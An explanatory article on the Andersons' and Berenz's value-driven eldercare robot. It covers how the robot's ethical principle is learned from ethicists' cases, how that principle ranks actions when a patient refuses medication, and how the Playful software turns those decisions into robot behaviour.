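# The Value-Driven Eldercare Robot of Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2019)

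## The robot, its makers and the method behind it

The value-driven eldercare robot is a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It chooses each action using an ethical principle learned from ethicists' judgments. It reminds patients to take their medication, keeps them company, looks for useful tasks and notifies a human overseer when a patient will not cooperate. It also charges its own battery, and it uses the same principle to decide when charging should come before its other tasks. The work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical decision-making into machines.

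*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presented the robot in simulated and physical form. The *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published the article online in October 2018 and in print in March 2019. An earlier paper on the work, *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco on 4 February 2017.

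Michael Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specializes in applied ethics. The two are married, and the 2010 UConn Today profile *The Ethical Robot* describes their earlier Nao robot as the first robot with ethical programming. Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, joined them later and contributed Playful, the software that runs the physical robot's behavior. The three call their method case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB) because the robot's behavior follows a principle derived from cases on which ethicists agree.

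### Prima facie duties

The Andersons' first attempt at computing ethics was a program named Jeremy, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. Jeremy applied a single rule, that of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. For each action, the user roughly estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely that was. Jeremy converted the amount to a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It then multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total.

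So a machine could follow at least one serious ethical theory, but that theory can permit killing one person to save five, a result most ethicists reject. Anderson and colleagues had a similar objection to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only in ways that everyone could adopt. In their view, any theory with one absolute principle fails to account for conflicts between obligations.

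They were not satisfied with a fixed ranking of several rules either. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the first two. Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, cite Asimov's own story *The Bicentennial Man*, in which bullies command a robot to dismantle itself. Obedience ranks above self-protection, and resisting would mean hurting the bullies, so the laws give the robot no permissible way to save itself. Under a fixed ranking, this is true however little the command matters and however much the robot stands to lose.

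The Andersons turned instead to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of prima facie duties, which bind unless another duty outweighs them in the situation. People should generally keep promises, for instance, but should break a trivial one to prevent great harm. Ross's seven duties are keeping promises, making amends, returning favors, treating people justly, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Only some of these duties concern consequences, so the list includes what is plausible in both utilitarianism and Kant's ethics without making either absolute.

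Ross gave no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, beyond consulting one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then excuse almost anything by claiming that the duty in its favor mattered most. The team writes in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, that the prospect of solving this problem with computers was a major reason their ethicist took up machine ethics. Their solution draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who recommended going back and forth between judgments about particular cases and general principles, correcting each in light of the other. The team collects cases with an agreed answer, has a program derive a general principle from them, and revises it when further cases contradict it.

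### Features, duty profiles, cases and principles

GenEth is the program that generalizes. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain it with a dilemma about assisted driving. A driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and an automatic system can either take control or leave the driver alone.

An ethically relevant feature is something about an action that matters morally, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which the feature is present or absent. Each feature comes with a duty, either to maximize it or to minimize it. An action's duty profile is the list of numbers showing how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty.

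If there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear, the relevant duties are to prevent a collision, to stay in the lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. Taking control has the profile (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone has (1, −1, 1). Ethicists prefer leaving the driver alone. A case records this judgment as the preferable action's profile minus the other one's, here (0, 0, 2). Reversing the subtraction gives a negative case, (0, 0, −2), which is an example of a preference that the program should reject.

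A principle is a learned rule that determines whether one action is ethically preferable to another. It consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference between the two actions' values for every duty. Action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if at least one clause has Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every duty i, where Δdᵢ is a₁'s value for the duty minus a₂'s, and vᵢ is the clause's minimum for that duty. If a minimum is negative, a₁ can satisfy the clause even when its value for that duty is somewhat lower than a₂'s.

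Anderson and Anderson rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a weight and adding up the results, because fixed weights cannot reproduce some combinations of judgments that ethicists make. An example appears in the 2006 article on MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. Accepting differs from trying again by −4 for avoiding harm, −4 for doing good and 3 for autonomy. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he or she falsely believes the cancer is gone, and the right answer is to try again. Trying again differs from accepting by 2, 2 and −2. If the three weights are h, g and a, the antibiotic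 case requires 3a > 4(h + g) and the chemotherapy case requires h + g > a. Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible for any positive weight, but separate clauses can accommodate both judgments.

### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth starts with no features or duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions and then a series of cases, stating for each case the relevant features, their degrees and the preferable action. If a feature is present in the preferable action or absent from the other, GenEth infers a duty to maximize it, and in the opposite situation a duty to minimize it. The program then looks for a principle that accepts every positive case and rejects every negative one. It does this by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples marked true or false.

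GenEth starts its search with a principle that accepts any pair of actions in either order, which amounts to treating all actions as equally preferable. In the lane-change case the degrees run from −1 to 1, so differences can run from −2 to 2, and GenEth sets all three minimums to −2, giving the clause (−2, −2, −2). It then raises the minimums until the clause rejects the negative case. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough, because (−2, −2, −1) accepts (0, 0, 2) and rejects (0, 0, −2).

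Next the ethicist enters a case in which a driver keeps weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. This time taking control is preferable, and the case is (0, 2, −2). GenEth goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and raises the minimums to (−2, −1, −1). This clause excludes both negative cases, but also the new positive one, in which autonomy is worse by 2. GenEth keeps the clause for the lane-change case and adds a second, (−2, 1, −2), for the weaving driver. An action is now preferable if it is at least 1 better on staying in the lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on either staying in the lane or autonomy.

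Two cases can have identical descriptions in GenEth but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are right, the descriptions must have left something out, and the ethicist has to supply either a new feature, with its duty, or a wider scale for an existing feature. Two other driving cases illustrate this. In one, a driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital, and the system should not interfere. In the other, a driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the system should take control. If the only features were autonomy and the speed limit, each on a scale from −1 to 1, both cases would have the same profile and no principle could fit both verdicts. In the Andersons' versions, the hospital case includes a further duty, to prevent harm to persons, and the reckless driver's speeding has a degree of 2, while the hospital driver's has a degree of 1.

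GenEth makes each principle no more specific than its cases require, so that it also covers situations that nobody entered, but this can leave a principle unable to decide between two actions. After six driving cases the principle had five clauses. One of them needs only a better score on staying in the lane, and another needs only a better score on preventing harm to persons. If a car could avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, swerving and staying would each satisfy one of these clauses, and the two would count as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the result. They defend the method on the grounds that agreed cases in ethics are scarce, which makes statistical learning less suitable, and that each clause can be traced to the cases behind it, so a system can cite them to explain an action.

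### From the medication reminder of 2010 to the later robot

The Andersons had put a learned principle into a robot before they published GenEth. Their 2010 robot, a Nao made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, had the single job of managing a patient's medication. It could walk to the patient, bring the medication, talk with the patient about it and e-mail an overseer if the patient did not comply. It balanced three duties: to secure the benefit of the medication, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assumed to be adult and competent. Reminding the patient too often, or notifying the overseer too soon, would violate the patient's autonomy.

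The timing depended on figures from the overseer, typically a physician: the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the hours until that harm would be complete, the greatest benefit expected from the dose, and the hours until the patient would lose that benefit. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that the program used these figures to calculate how quickly each duty level should change, then raised or lowered the levels as time passed. The robot issued a reminder once that became preferable to not reminding. It notified the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. A missed dose that could do serious harm within a few hours would thus lead to a much earlier notification than one with mild effects over several days.

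Under the principle Anderson and Anderson stated in 2010, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not challenging it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. MedEthEx had learned a similar principle, but it allowed a challenge only if the patient's decision was less than fully autonomous. That condition protected the religious patient who refused the antibiotic. The 2010 wording omits the condition, so on a literal reading the robot would keep reminding that patient.

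The later robot has more to do than the earlier one and assesses its situation differently. The slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) list its actions, its duties and its perceptions, which are true-or-false facts about the current situation.

| | Nao of 2010 | Later robot |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Dose time, greatest harm and benefit, and the hours each takes | Ten perceptions: two about the battery (low, full), three about medication (reminder due, reminder given, medication refused), three about the patient's activity (engaged, not interacting, immobile for a long time) and two about warnings (given, ignored) |
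| Actions | Remind, accept the patient's decision, notify | Charge, remind, engage, warn, notify, seek task |
| Duties | Promote benefit, prevent harm, respect autonomy | Honor commitments, maintain readiness, minimize harm, maximize good, minimize non-interaction, respect autonomy, prevent immobility |

The perceptions determine the action matrix, a table of the duty profiles of all six actions in the situation. In a sample matrix from the slides, reminding satisfies the duty to honor commitments by 1 and violates the duty to maintain readiness by 1. Charging does the reverse, and the two actions are equal on every other duty. The principle selects reminding. True-or-false perceptions make it easier to compare such different activities, but none of the ten records how much harm a missed dose would do, and the 2010 robot's timing depended on that figure.

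### Ranking every action

The robot weighs its battery against a patient's medication because Anderson and Anderson argue that some of a machine's most basic choices have an ethical side. Even staying fully awake uses more energy than sleeping and shortens the machine's life. They therefore want the principle to choose the best action at every moment. A system that only vetoes unacceptable actions could keep a robot from hurting someone, but it would give the robot no reason to fetch help.

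They illustrate this with EthEl, an imaginary eldercare robot. EthEl is making its rounds when a resident in distress asks for a nurse. Ignoring the request would violate the duty to prevent harm, so finding a nurse moves to the top of the ranking and EthEl pauses its rounds. Later, a resident who is busy talking puts off a medication that would make him more comfortable. Little is at stake yet, so EthEl respects his autonomy and accepts the delay. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the dose. When the resident ignores the robot, EthEl informs a nurse.

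The program ranks the available actions by using the principle to compare them in pairs. If several tie for first place, the robot may take any of them. It then carries out the chosen action through smaller steps that the Andersons do not regard as ethically significant in themselves. The program ranks only the actions that the designers listed, so the robot cannot choose a better action that they left out.

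Sorting also requires the pairwise comparisons to be transitive. The Andersons describe the ordering this way, but the form of a principle does not guarantee it. For example, if three actions differ only in autonomy, with values of −1, 0 and 1, the two-clause driving principle accepts the first over the second and the second over the third, because each is worse by only 1. But it rejects the first over the third, which is worse by 2. This problem cannot arise in the driving dilemma, which has only two actions, but with six, the top-ranked action could depend on the order in which the program compares them, unless the learned minimums rule this out.

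## How the robot decides what to do when a patient refuses medication

The robot chooses among six actions by using a principle to compare their duty profiles. Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University in China worked with the Andersons on a formal model of the robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives the numbers for the profiles and the principle. The principle comes from the IEEE article by Anderson and colleagues. Their 2019 revision of the 2018 paper added a case in which a patient has refused a dose.

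### From sensors to an action

Each time the robot chooses an action, it starts with information from the overseer and data from its sensors, such as the battery level, movement, camera images and the patient's spoken replies. It reduces all this to the ten perceptions.

A decision tree then turns the perceptions into duty profiles. The tree is a series of questions about the perceptions, in which each answer determines the next question. ID3, a standard learning algorithm, built the tree from examples. Ten true-or-false perceptions have 1,024 possible combinations, although some make no sense, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. Because the tree generalizes from its examples, nobody has to write an action matrix for every combination.

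After using the tree to estimate how each action would affect each duty, the program sorts the six actions by the principle, and the robot carries out the first one. The principle determines which duties matter more when they conflict. When the situation changes, the robot's perceptions change too, so the next round can have a different result.

### The ten clauses

The principle has ten clauses. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's profile from the first's and checks whether the result meets every minimum in at least one row of this table. A higher number is always better, so a positive difference under "Harm" means the first action does more to minimize harm.

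| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
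| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Some of these minimums have no effect. The values in the published matrices run from −2 to 2, so two actions can differ by at most 4 on any duty, and a minimum of −4 allows any loss. The values for good to the patient are always −1 or 1, so a minimum of −2 allows any loss on that duty. Values for commitments run from −1 to 1, but no clause allows a loss of more than 1 on that duty, so an action that is 2 worse on commitments cannot be preferable.

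Most clauses set how large a gain on one duty must be to make up for losses on others. Under clause 4, a gain of 1 in good to the patient makes up for a loss of up to 3 in readiness, as long as nothing else gets worse. Under clause 9, a gain of 3 in readiness makes up for any loss of good to the patient. Clause 1 gives great weight to a patient who has stopped moving, since a gain of 2 in preventing immobility makes up for any amount of harm, provided that the loss on commitments is at most 1.

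Clause 5 requires no gain. An action meets it by being at most 1 worse than its rival on readiness and no worse on anything else, so two identical actions each meet it against the other. Meeting a clause therefore shows only that an action is at least as good as its rival. To show that it is better, one must also subtract in the opposite order and find that the result meets no clause.

### The refusal

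In the refusal case, it is time for the patient's medication, the robot has reminded the patient, and the patient has refused. At first, the robot perceives its battery as both low and fully charged. To resolve this contradiction, Liao and colleagues add a reasoning step that the original robot did not have, and the result is that the battery is low. The remaining perceptions are false, so the patient is not immobile, for example, and the robot has not yet given a warning. The table shows the action matrix, with one column for each action. It omits non-interaction and immobility because both are 0 for all six actions.

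| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Warning and notifying are the only actions that help minimize harm and the only ones that violate the patient's autonomy. Notifying violates it more than warning does. Reminding the patient again has no positive value on any duty.

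Warning and notifying have the same values except on autonomy, where warning has −1 and notifying has −2. Subtracting the values for notifying from those for warning gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with the seven duties in the same order as in the table of clauses. This difference meets clause 5 because warning is no worse on any duty, and clause 3 because warning is better by 1 on autonomy. The reverse difference, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0), meets no clause. Warning is better than notifying because it is just as good at preventing harm and intrudes less.

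The robot prefers warning the patient to seeking a task, even though seeking a task does more good and does not interfere with the patient's autonomy. Warn minus seek task is (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −1, 0). The gain of 2 in minimizing harm satisfies clause 7, which requires a gain of at least 1 and permits the losses of 2 in good and 1 in autonomy. Clause 10 is not satisfied, because it permits a loss of only 1 in good. No clause supports the reverse preference, because seeking a task is 2 worse on harm and no better on immobility.

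The same calculation for the other pairs gives the rest of the ranking.

| Comparison | Difference | Clauses met |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over charge | (0, −2, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Warn over engage | (0, 2, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Warn over remind | (1, 2, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) | 7, 8, 10 |
| Notify over charge | (0, −2, 2, 0, 0, −2, 0) | 7, 10 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | 7 |
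| Charge over seek task | (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0) | 9 |
| Seek task over charge | (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Charge over engage | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 9 |
| Seek task over engage | (0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 8 |

Warning ranks first and notifying second. Charging and seeking a task tie for third because each satisfies a clause when compared with the other. Engaging ranks fifth and reminding last. If the battery were not low, warning would still rank first, but charging would score only 1 for readiness. Its lead over seeking a task would then be too small to satisfy clause 9, so seeking a task would rank third alone.

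### How much autonomy counts

Clause 7 determines most of this ranking, and it puts no limit on the loss of autonomy. Under this clause, the robot prefers an action that is at least one point better at preventing harm, provided the action is no more than one point worse on commitments and no worse on immobility. Autonomy helps decide between warning and notifying only because the two are equally good at preventing harm. If warning were not available, the robot would notify the overseer at once, even though notifying has the worst autonomy score in the matrix.

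The result therefore depends heavily on the harm values, which come from the decision tree. Suppose the tree gave all six actions a 0 for harm, as it might for a vitamin pill that the patient can safely skip. Charge minus warn would be (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which meets clauses 3 and 5, and seek task minus warn would be (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0), which meets clauses 3, 4 and 5. Charging and seeking a task would tie for first, and the robot would leave the patient alone. But no perception distinguishes a vitamin pill from a heart drug, or indicates why the patient refused. A competent adult with a considered objection and a confused patient who has misunderstood the label both make "refused medication" true, and if the other nine perceptions are the same, both get the same warning.

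The tree also has to produce any escalation from warning to notifying. With the values above, warning always ranks above notifying, so the robot would keep warning indefinitely. For notifying to rank higher once the patient has ignored a warning, the profiles have to change. Lowering warning's harm value from 1 to 0 while keeping notifying's at 1 would be enough. Notify minus warn would then be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0), which satisfies clause 7.

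### Before the refusal

The ten clauses also explain why reminding comes first in the sample matrix in the 2017 slides by Anderson and colleagues. In that matrix, reminding has a value of 1 for honoring commitments, and the other five actions have −1.

Subtracting the values for charging from those for reminding gives (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so reminding is 2 better on commitments and 2 worse on readiness. This meets clause 8, which requires a gain of at least 1 in commitments and permits a loss of up to 3 in readiness. It does not meet clause 5, which permits a loss of only 1 in readiness. Seeking a task does more good to the patient than reminding, but reminding minus seeking a task is (2, 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which also meets clause 8. No other action is preferable to reminding, because each is 2 worse on commitments and no clause permits that loss.

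Before a refusal, the full order is remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify. After a refusal, warning and notifying move to the top and reminding drops to last. The robot applies the same principle in both situations. The ranking changes because reminding no longer honors a commitment, while warning and notifying now prevent harm.

### Ties and gaps

The tie between charging and seeking a task has no effect in the refusal case, because two other actions rank higher. It matters more in an example from the original version of Liao and colleagues' paper. In that example, the battery is low and the other nine perceptions are false. Charging has the profile (0, 2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) and seeking a task has (0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

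Liao and colleagues conclude that charging is the only justified action, citing clause 9 to show that it is preferable to seeking a task. Clause 9 does support that preference, but the reverse comparison, seek task minus charge, is (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies clause 4 with readiness exactly at the clause's minimum. Seeking a task also satisfies a clause against each of the other four actions, so under the printed principle it ties with charging for first place, and a robot with a low battery could seek a task instead of charging.

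The Andersons probably did not intend this. GenEth has to reject the reverse of every case an ethicist enters, so if an ethicist had entered this pair with charging as the right answer, clause 4 could not have accepted seeking a task. Either the pair was not a training case or the printed clause contains an error. If clause 4's readiness minimum were −2 instead of −3, charging would win outright.

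The principle can also fail to rank a pair of actions. Suppose a reminder falls due while the battery is low. If the tree combined the commitment values from the slides with the readiness values from the low-battery example, remind minus charge would be (2, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The loss in readiness is too large to satisfy clause 8, and the difference satisfies no other clause. Charge minus remind would be (−2, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which fails every clause because of the loss in commitments. With these values, the principle could not determine whether the robot should remind the patient or charge first, though the tree might assign different values in that situation.

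### Whether the actions can always be ranked

Anderson and Anderson treat the comparisons as transitive, so if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C. Liao and colleagues state transitivity as a proposition and argue that if the same clause ranks one action at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third by that clause.

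This argument fails when a clause has negative minimums, because two permitted losses can add up to one that exceeds the limit, as in the driving example. The argument also doesn't cover pairs that meet different clauses. A constructed example, not taken from the Andersons' work, shows that the ten clauses can produce a circle. Its three actions differ only in readiness and good to the patient, and all their other values are 0.

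| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 |

A minus B is −2 on readiness and 1 on good, which meets clause 4, so A is preferable to B. B minus C is the same, so B is preferable to C. But A minus C is −4 on readiness and 2 on good. Clause 4 permits a loss of at most 3 in readiness, and the difference meets no other clause. C minus A is 4 on readiness and −2 on good, which meets clause 9, so C is preferable to A and the three preferences form a cycle. None of the reverse comparisons meets any clause, so these are not ties.

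No ranking of the three actions agrees with all three comparisons, but a sorting program would still return one. Suppose it goes through the actions one at a time and keeps the better of each pair. If it takes them in the order A, B, C, it keeps A over B and then C over A, so the robot does C. In the order B, C, A it ends with A, and in the order C, A, B it ends with B. The robot's action therefore depends on the order of the list, even when the situation and the principle are the same.

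The published examples contain no such circle. C has the same values for readiness and good as charging with a low battery, and A's values are close to those of seeking a task, but no action corresponds to B because every action in those examples has a value of either −1 or 1 for good. The robot could encounter a circle only if its decision tree can produce a matrix that contains one. There are at most 1,024 combinations of perceptions and 20 possible trios among the six actions, so a computer could check them all before the robot is used with patients.

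## From simulation to a physical Nao

The principle gives the robot only the name of an action, such as "warn". In a simulation, the program can set "refused medication" to true and show which action comes first. A physical robot has to detect the refusal with its sensors, and it may have to cross a room to respond.

When the Andersons and Berenz presented the simulated robot at the San Francisco workshop in February 2017, they were already working on connecting it to a physical one. For details of that connection, *The Playful Software Platform* (Berenz and Schaal, 2018) cites a paper that the three gave at a workshop in Phoenix in February 2016.

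Berenz and Schaal call the demonstration on the Nao a proof of concept. It would take a trial with older people to learn, for example, how often the robot mistakes a mumbled answer for a refusal and whether patients miss fewer doses when the robot is there.

### Actions and perceptions on a physical robot

Liao and colleagues describe the events that call for each action and what the robot then does.

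| Action | Event | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | The battery is low | Charges until it has enough power |
| Remind | A dose is due | Reminds the patient, fetches the medication and brings it |
| Engage | The patient has not moved for some time | Tries to get a response |
| Warn | The patient refuses medication or does not respond | Tells the patient that it will notify the overseer |
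| Notify | The patient does not respond positively to a warning | Contacts the overseer |
| Seek task | Nothing needs doing | Returns to a position from which it looks for tasks |

Most of the robot's actions take time, and reminding has several steps. The principle treats reminding as one action with one duty profile, whether the robot is speaking, walking or holding the medication.

The robot's perceptions depend on its sensors, the overseer and the program's own records. "Low battery" and "fully charged" must come from the battery level. "Refused medication" probably comes from the patient's spoken replies, and "persistent immobility" from motion detection and the camera. The overseer supplies the medication schedule, which the program can compare with a clock to tell when a reminder is due. "Reminded" and "warned" describe the robot's own past actions, so the program can record them without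 a sensor. To detect "ignored warning", the program needs both a record of the warning and a time limit for the patient's reply. If the limit is too short, the robot will treat a slow reply as an ignored warning.

### Ten decisions a second

The 2017 slides by Anderson and colleagues show how a decision becomes movement. The ethical program passes the selected action to Playful. Playful works through NAOqi, the Nao's own software, which controls the motors. The movement changes what the sensors detect, and the process starts again.

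The team reports that the program could make about ten ethical decisions a second, or about 300 during a 30-second walk to a patient. Any of these decisions can change the preferred action, since the patient might call out a refusal or the battery might run low. The robot's behavior must therefore be interruptible. If it always finished one action before considering the next, it would keep walking and deliver a reminder that no longer made sense.

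Michael Anderson gave a faster rate in an interview for the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, saying that the robot makes a decision every hundredth of a second. He may have been speaking loosely, or a later version may have been faster. The difference matters little for medication, since a patient takes much longer than a tenth of a second to refuse.

Frequent decisions can also make a robot switch back and forth between actions. In an interview with two Greek philosophers, published as *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson was asked whether a machine could get stuck between two opposing duties. He answered that it could choose either one when time ran out. This is enough for a single decision, but a robot that decides ten times a second also has to make the same choice each time. Charging and seeking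 a task can tie under the published principle, and a robot that chose between them at random would keep turning toward the charger and away again. It could avoid this by staying with its current action until another is clearly preferable.

A perception that keeps switching between true and false can have the same effect. In the sample matrix from the slides, seeking a task ranks above charging. If the same values apply whenever the battery is not low and the patient needs nothing, the robot will leave the charger as soon as "low battery" becomes false and have to return a few minutes later. Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds, a low one for starting to charge and a higher one for stopping. Liao and colleagues' description of the robot charging until it has enough power suggests that the team did something similar.

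### From Targets-Drives-Means to Playful

Berenz had worked on interruptible behavior for years before the eldercare robot. In 2011 he and three colleagues presented Targets-Drives-Means, a framework for programming humanoid robots. *Targets-Drives-Means* (Berenz and Suzuki, 2014) describes the framework as declarative, meaning that a programmer states what the robot should do under which conditions instead of writing a sequence of steps.

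The Andersons and Berenz connected their ethical program to an extension of this framework called Fractal. Fractal filtered the sensor data to maintain an estimate of the robot's surroundings, and it could rearrange the flow of data between its modules while the robot was running. It also included a library of behaviors, which more urgent behaviors could interrupt. The team used the name Fractal in April 2017, but its slides from the same month name Playful instead. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Launch of Playful, a success* (2018), Berenz had by then been developing Playful for five years, so Fractal may have been an earlier name for the same software.

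In that announcement, Berenz complains that humanoid robots in Japanese hotels, airports and shops often have only scripted movements and speech. "The robots just stand there," he says. He blames a lack of software for coordinating what they can already do.

### How Playful works

In Playful, the keyword `whenever` makes the program recheck a condition at a fixed frequency, while an "if" statement in most programming languages checks it once, when the program reaches that line. With the line `walk_to, whenever far`, the robot starts walking toward something when it is far away and stops when it no longer is.

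A Playful script describes a behavior tree whose leaves are small pieces of Python code that read a sensor or control part of the robot. Branches group the leaves into larger behaviors. When Playful switches off a branch, it also switches off everything below it. Several leaves can run at once, so a robot can look at someone while walking toward them.

When two leaves need the same joint, the one with the higher priority gets it. The keyword `priority of` sets this number. Berenz and Schaal demonstrate this with a Nao that follows a ball. Following has priority 2 and searching has priority 1, so the robot searches only when it has not detected a ball for more than two seconds. Without priorities, it would alternate between the two. A priority can also be a formula that Playful recalculates as the robot moves. For example, if following has priority 2 + 1/distance, the robot follows the nearest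 of several balls.

The keyword `targeting` attaches a behavior to an object the robot has detected. Each time the robot detects a new ball, Playful adds a branch to the tree for following that ball. The branch reads the ball's latest position from a shared memory, so the robot can adjust its path when the ball moves. Playful keeps this information when the ball goes out of sight. An eldercare robot could therefore walk to where it last detected a patient, though the patient may have left by then.

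Playful's remaining keywords are `switch to` and `if`, which together move the robot from one state to another. The ball-following Nao uses the two-threshold method for charging, sitting down when its battery is low and resuming the chase only when the battery is high.

Berenz and Schaal also used Playful on Apollo, a robot with a humanoid upper body. Apollo could take a cup from a person and put it where the person indicated. By adding six lines to the script, they made the robot drop the cup it was holding when someone offered it another. They note that the software controlling Apollo's joints must remain stable when behaviors switch rapidly. The same applies to a walking Nao, which could fall if an interruption stopped its legs mid-step.

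### An interrupted reminder

The script below is an invented example in Playful's style, not the team's code. The conditions `remind_first` and `warn_first` are true when the principle ranks reminding or warning first, respectively.

```
patient_detection | out=patient
listening
targeting patient: remind, whenever remind_first
targeting patient: warn, whenever warn_first

remind:
    look_at
    walk_to, whenever far
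    say_reminder, whenever near

warn:
    look_at
    say_warning
```

The first two lines keep the robot looking and listening for the patient throughout. Suppose a dose is due, and the patient is across the room and refuses before the robot finishes its reminder. The program already counts the patient as reminded because the robot has started to speak.

| Moment | True perceptions | First-ranked action | What the robot does |
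|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is far away | Reminder due | Remind | Looks at the patient and walks |
| The robot arrives | Reminder due | Remind | Looks at the patient and starts the reminder |
| The patient refuses | Reminder due, reminded, refused | Warn | Stops the reminder and gives the warning |

When the patient refuses, the next ethical decision sets `remind_first` to false and `warn_first` to true. Playful then stops the whole reminder branch, including the unfinished sentence, and starts the warning branch, without needing a special rule for a refusal in the middle of a reminder.

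Some interruptions do not involve the principle. If the patient walks away during the reminder, `near` becomes false and `far` becomes true, so the robot stops talking and follows. Reminding is still the preferred action, and only the steps for carrying it out have changed.

Resuming after an interruption is harder. Berenz and Schaal point out that Playful has no concept of a task with a beginning and an end. If the patient changes their mind after the warning and the reminder branch becomes active again, `say_reminder` will start from the first word unless its code keeps track of where it stopped. The same problem could be dangerous when the robot fetches medication, because without a record of the dose it has already delivered, it could fetch a second one after an interruption.

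### Connecting the ranking to the robot

In the illustration, conditions switch on only the first-ranked action. In the eldercare robot, by contrast, Berenz and Schaal describe an ethical program that reads Playful's shared memory, continuously reassesses the situation and gives each main branch of the tree a priority based on how ethically desirable it is.

Priorities alone would not always be enough, because they have an effect only when two branches need the same part of the robot. In the refusal case, warning the patient ranks first and notifying the overseer second. Warning uses the robot's voice, but notifying may need neither its voice nor its joints. If both branches were active, the robot could notify the overseer while still warning the patient that it might, and warning would lose its advantage of being less intrusive. A programmer could prevent this with a `whenever` condition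 like the ones in the illustration, or by making every action reserve a shared resource so that only one can run at a time.

In their paper, which appeared online in May 2018, five months before the IEEE article, Berenz and Schaal state that nobody had yet validated Playful's links to higher-level planning and reasoning software. In the section on future work, however, they report that they had connected Playful to the Andersons' method, that the proof of concept on the Nao was under way and that they were preparing the latest results for publication. These statements are compatible because a robot that carries out the selected action shows that the connection can work, but validation would also require measuring its reliability, for instance how often the robot fails to stop an action that is no longer preferable.

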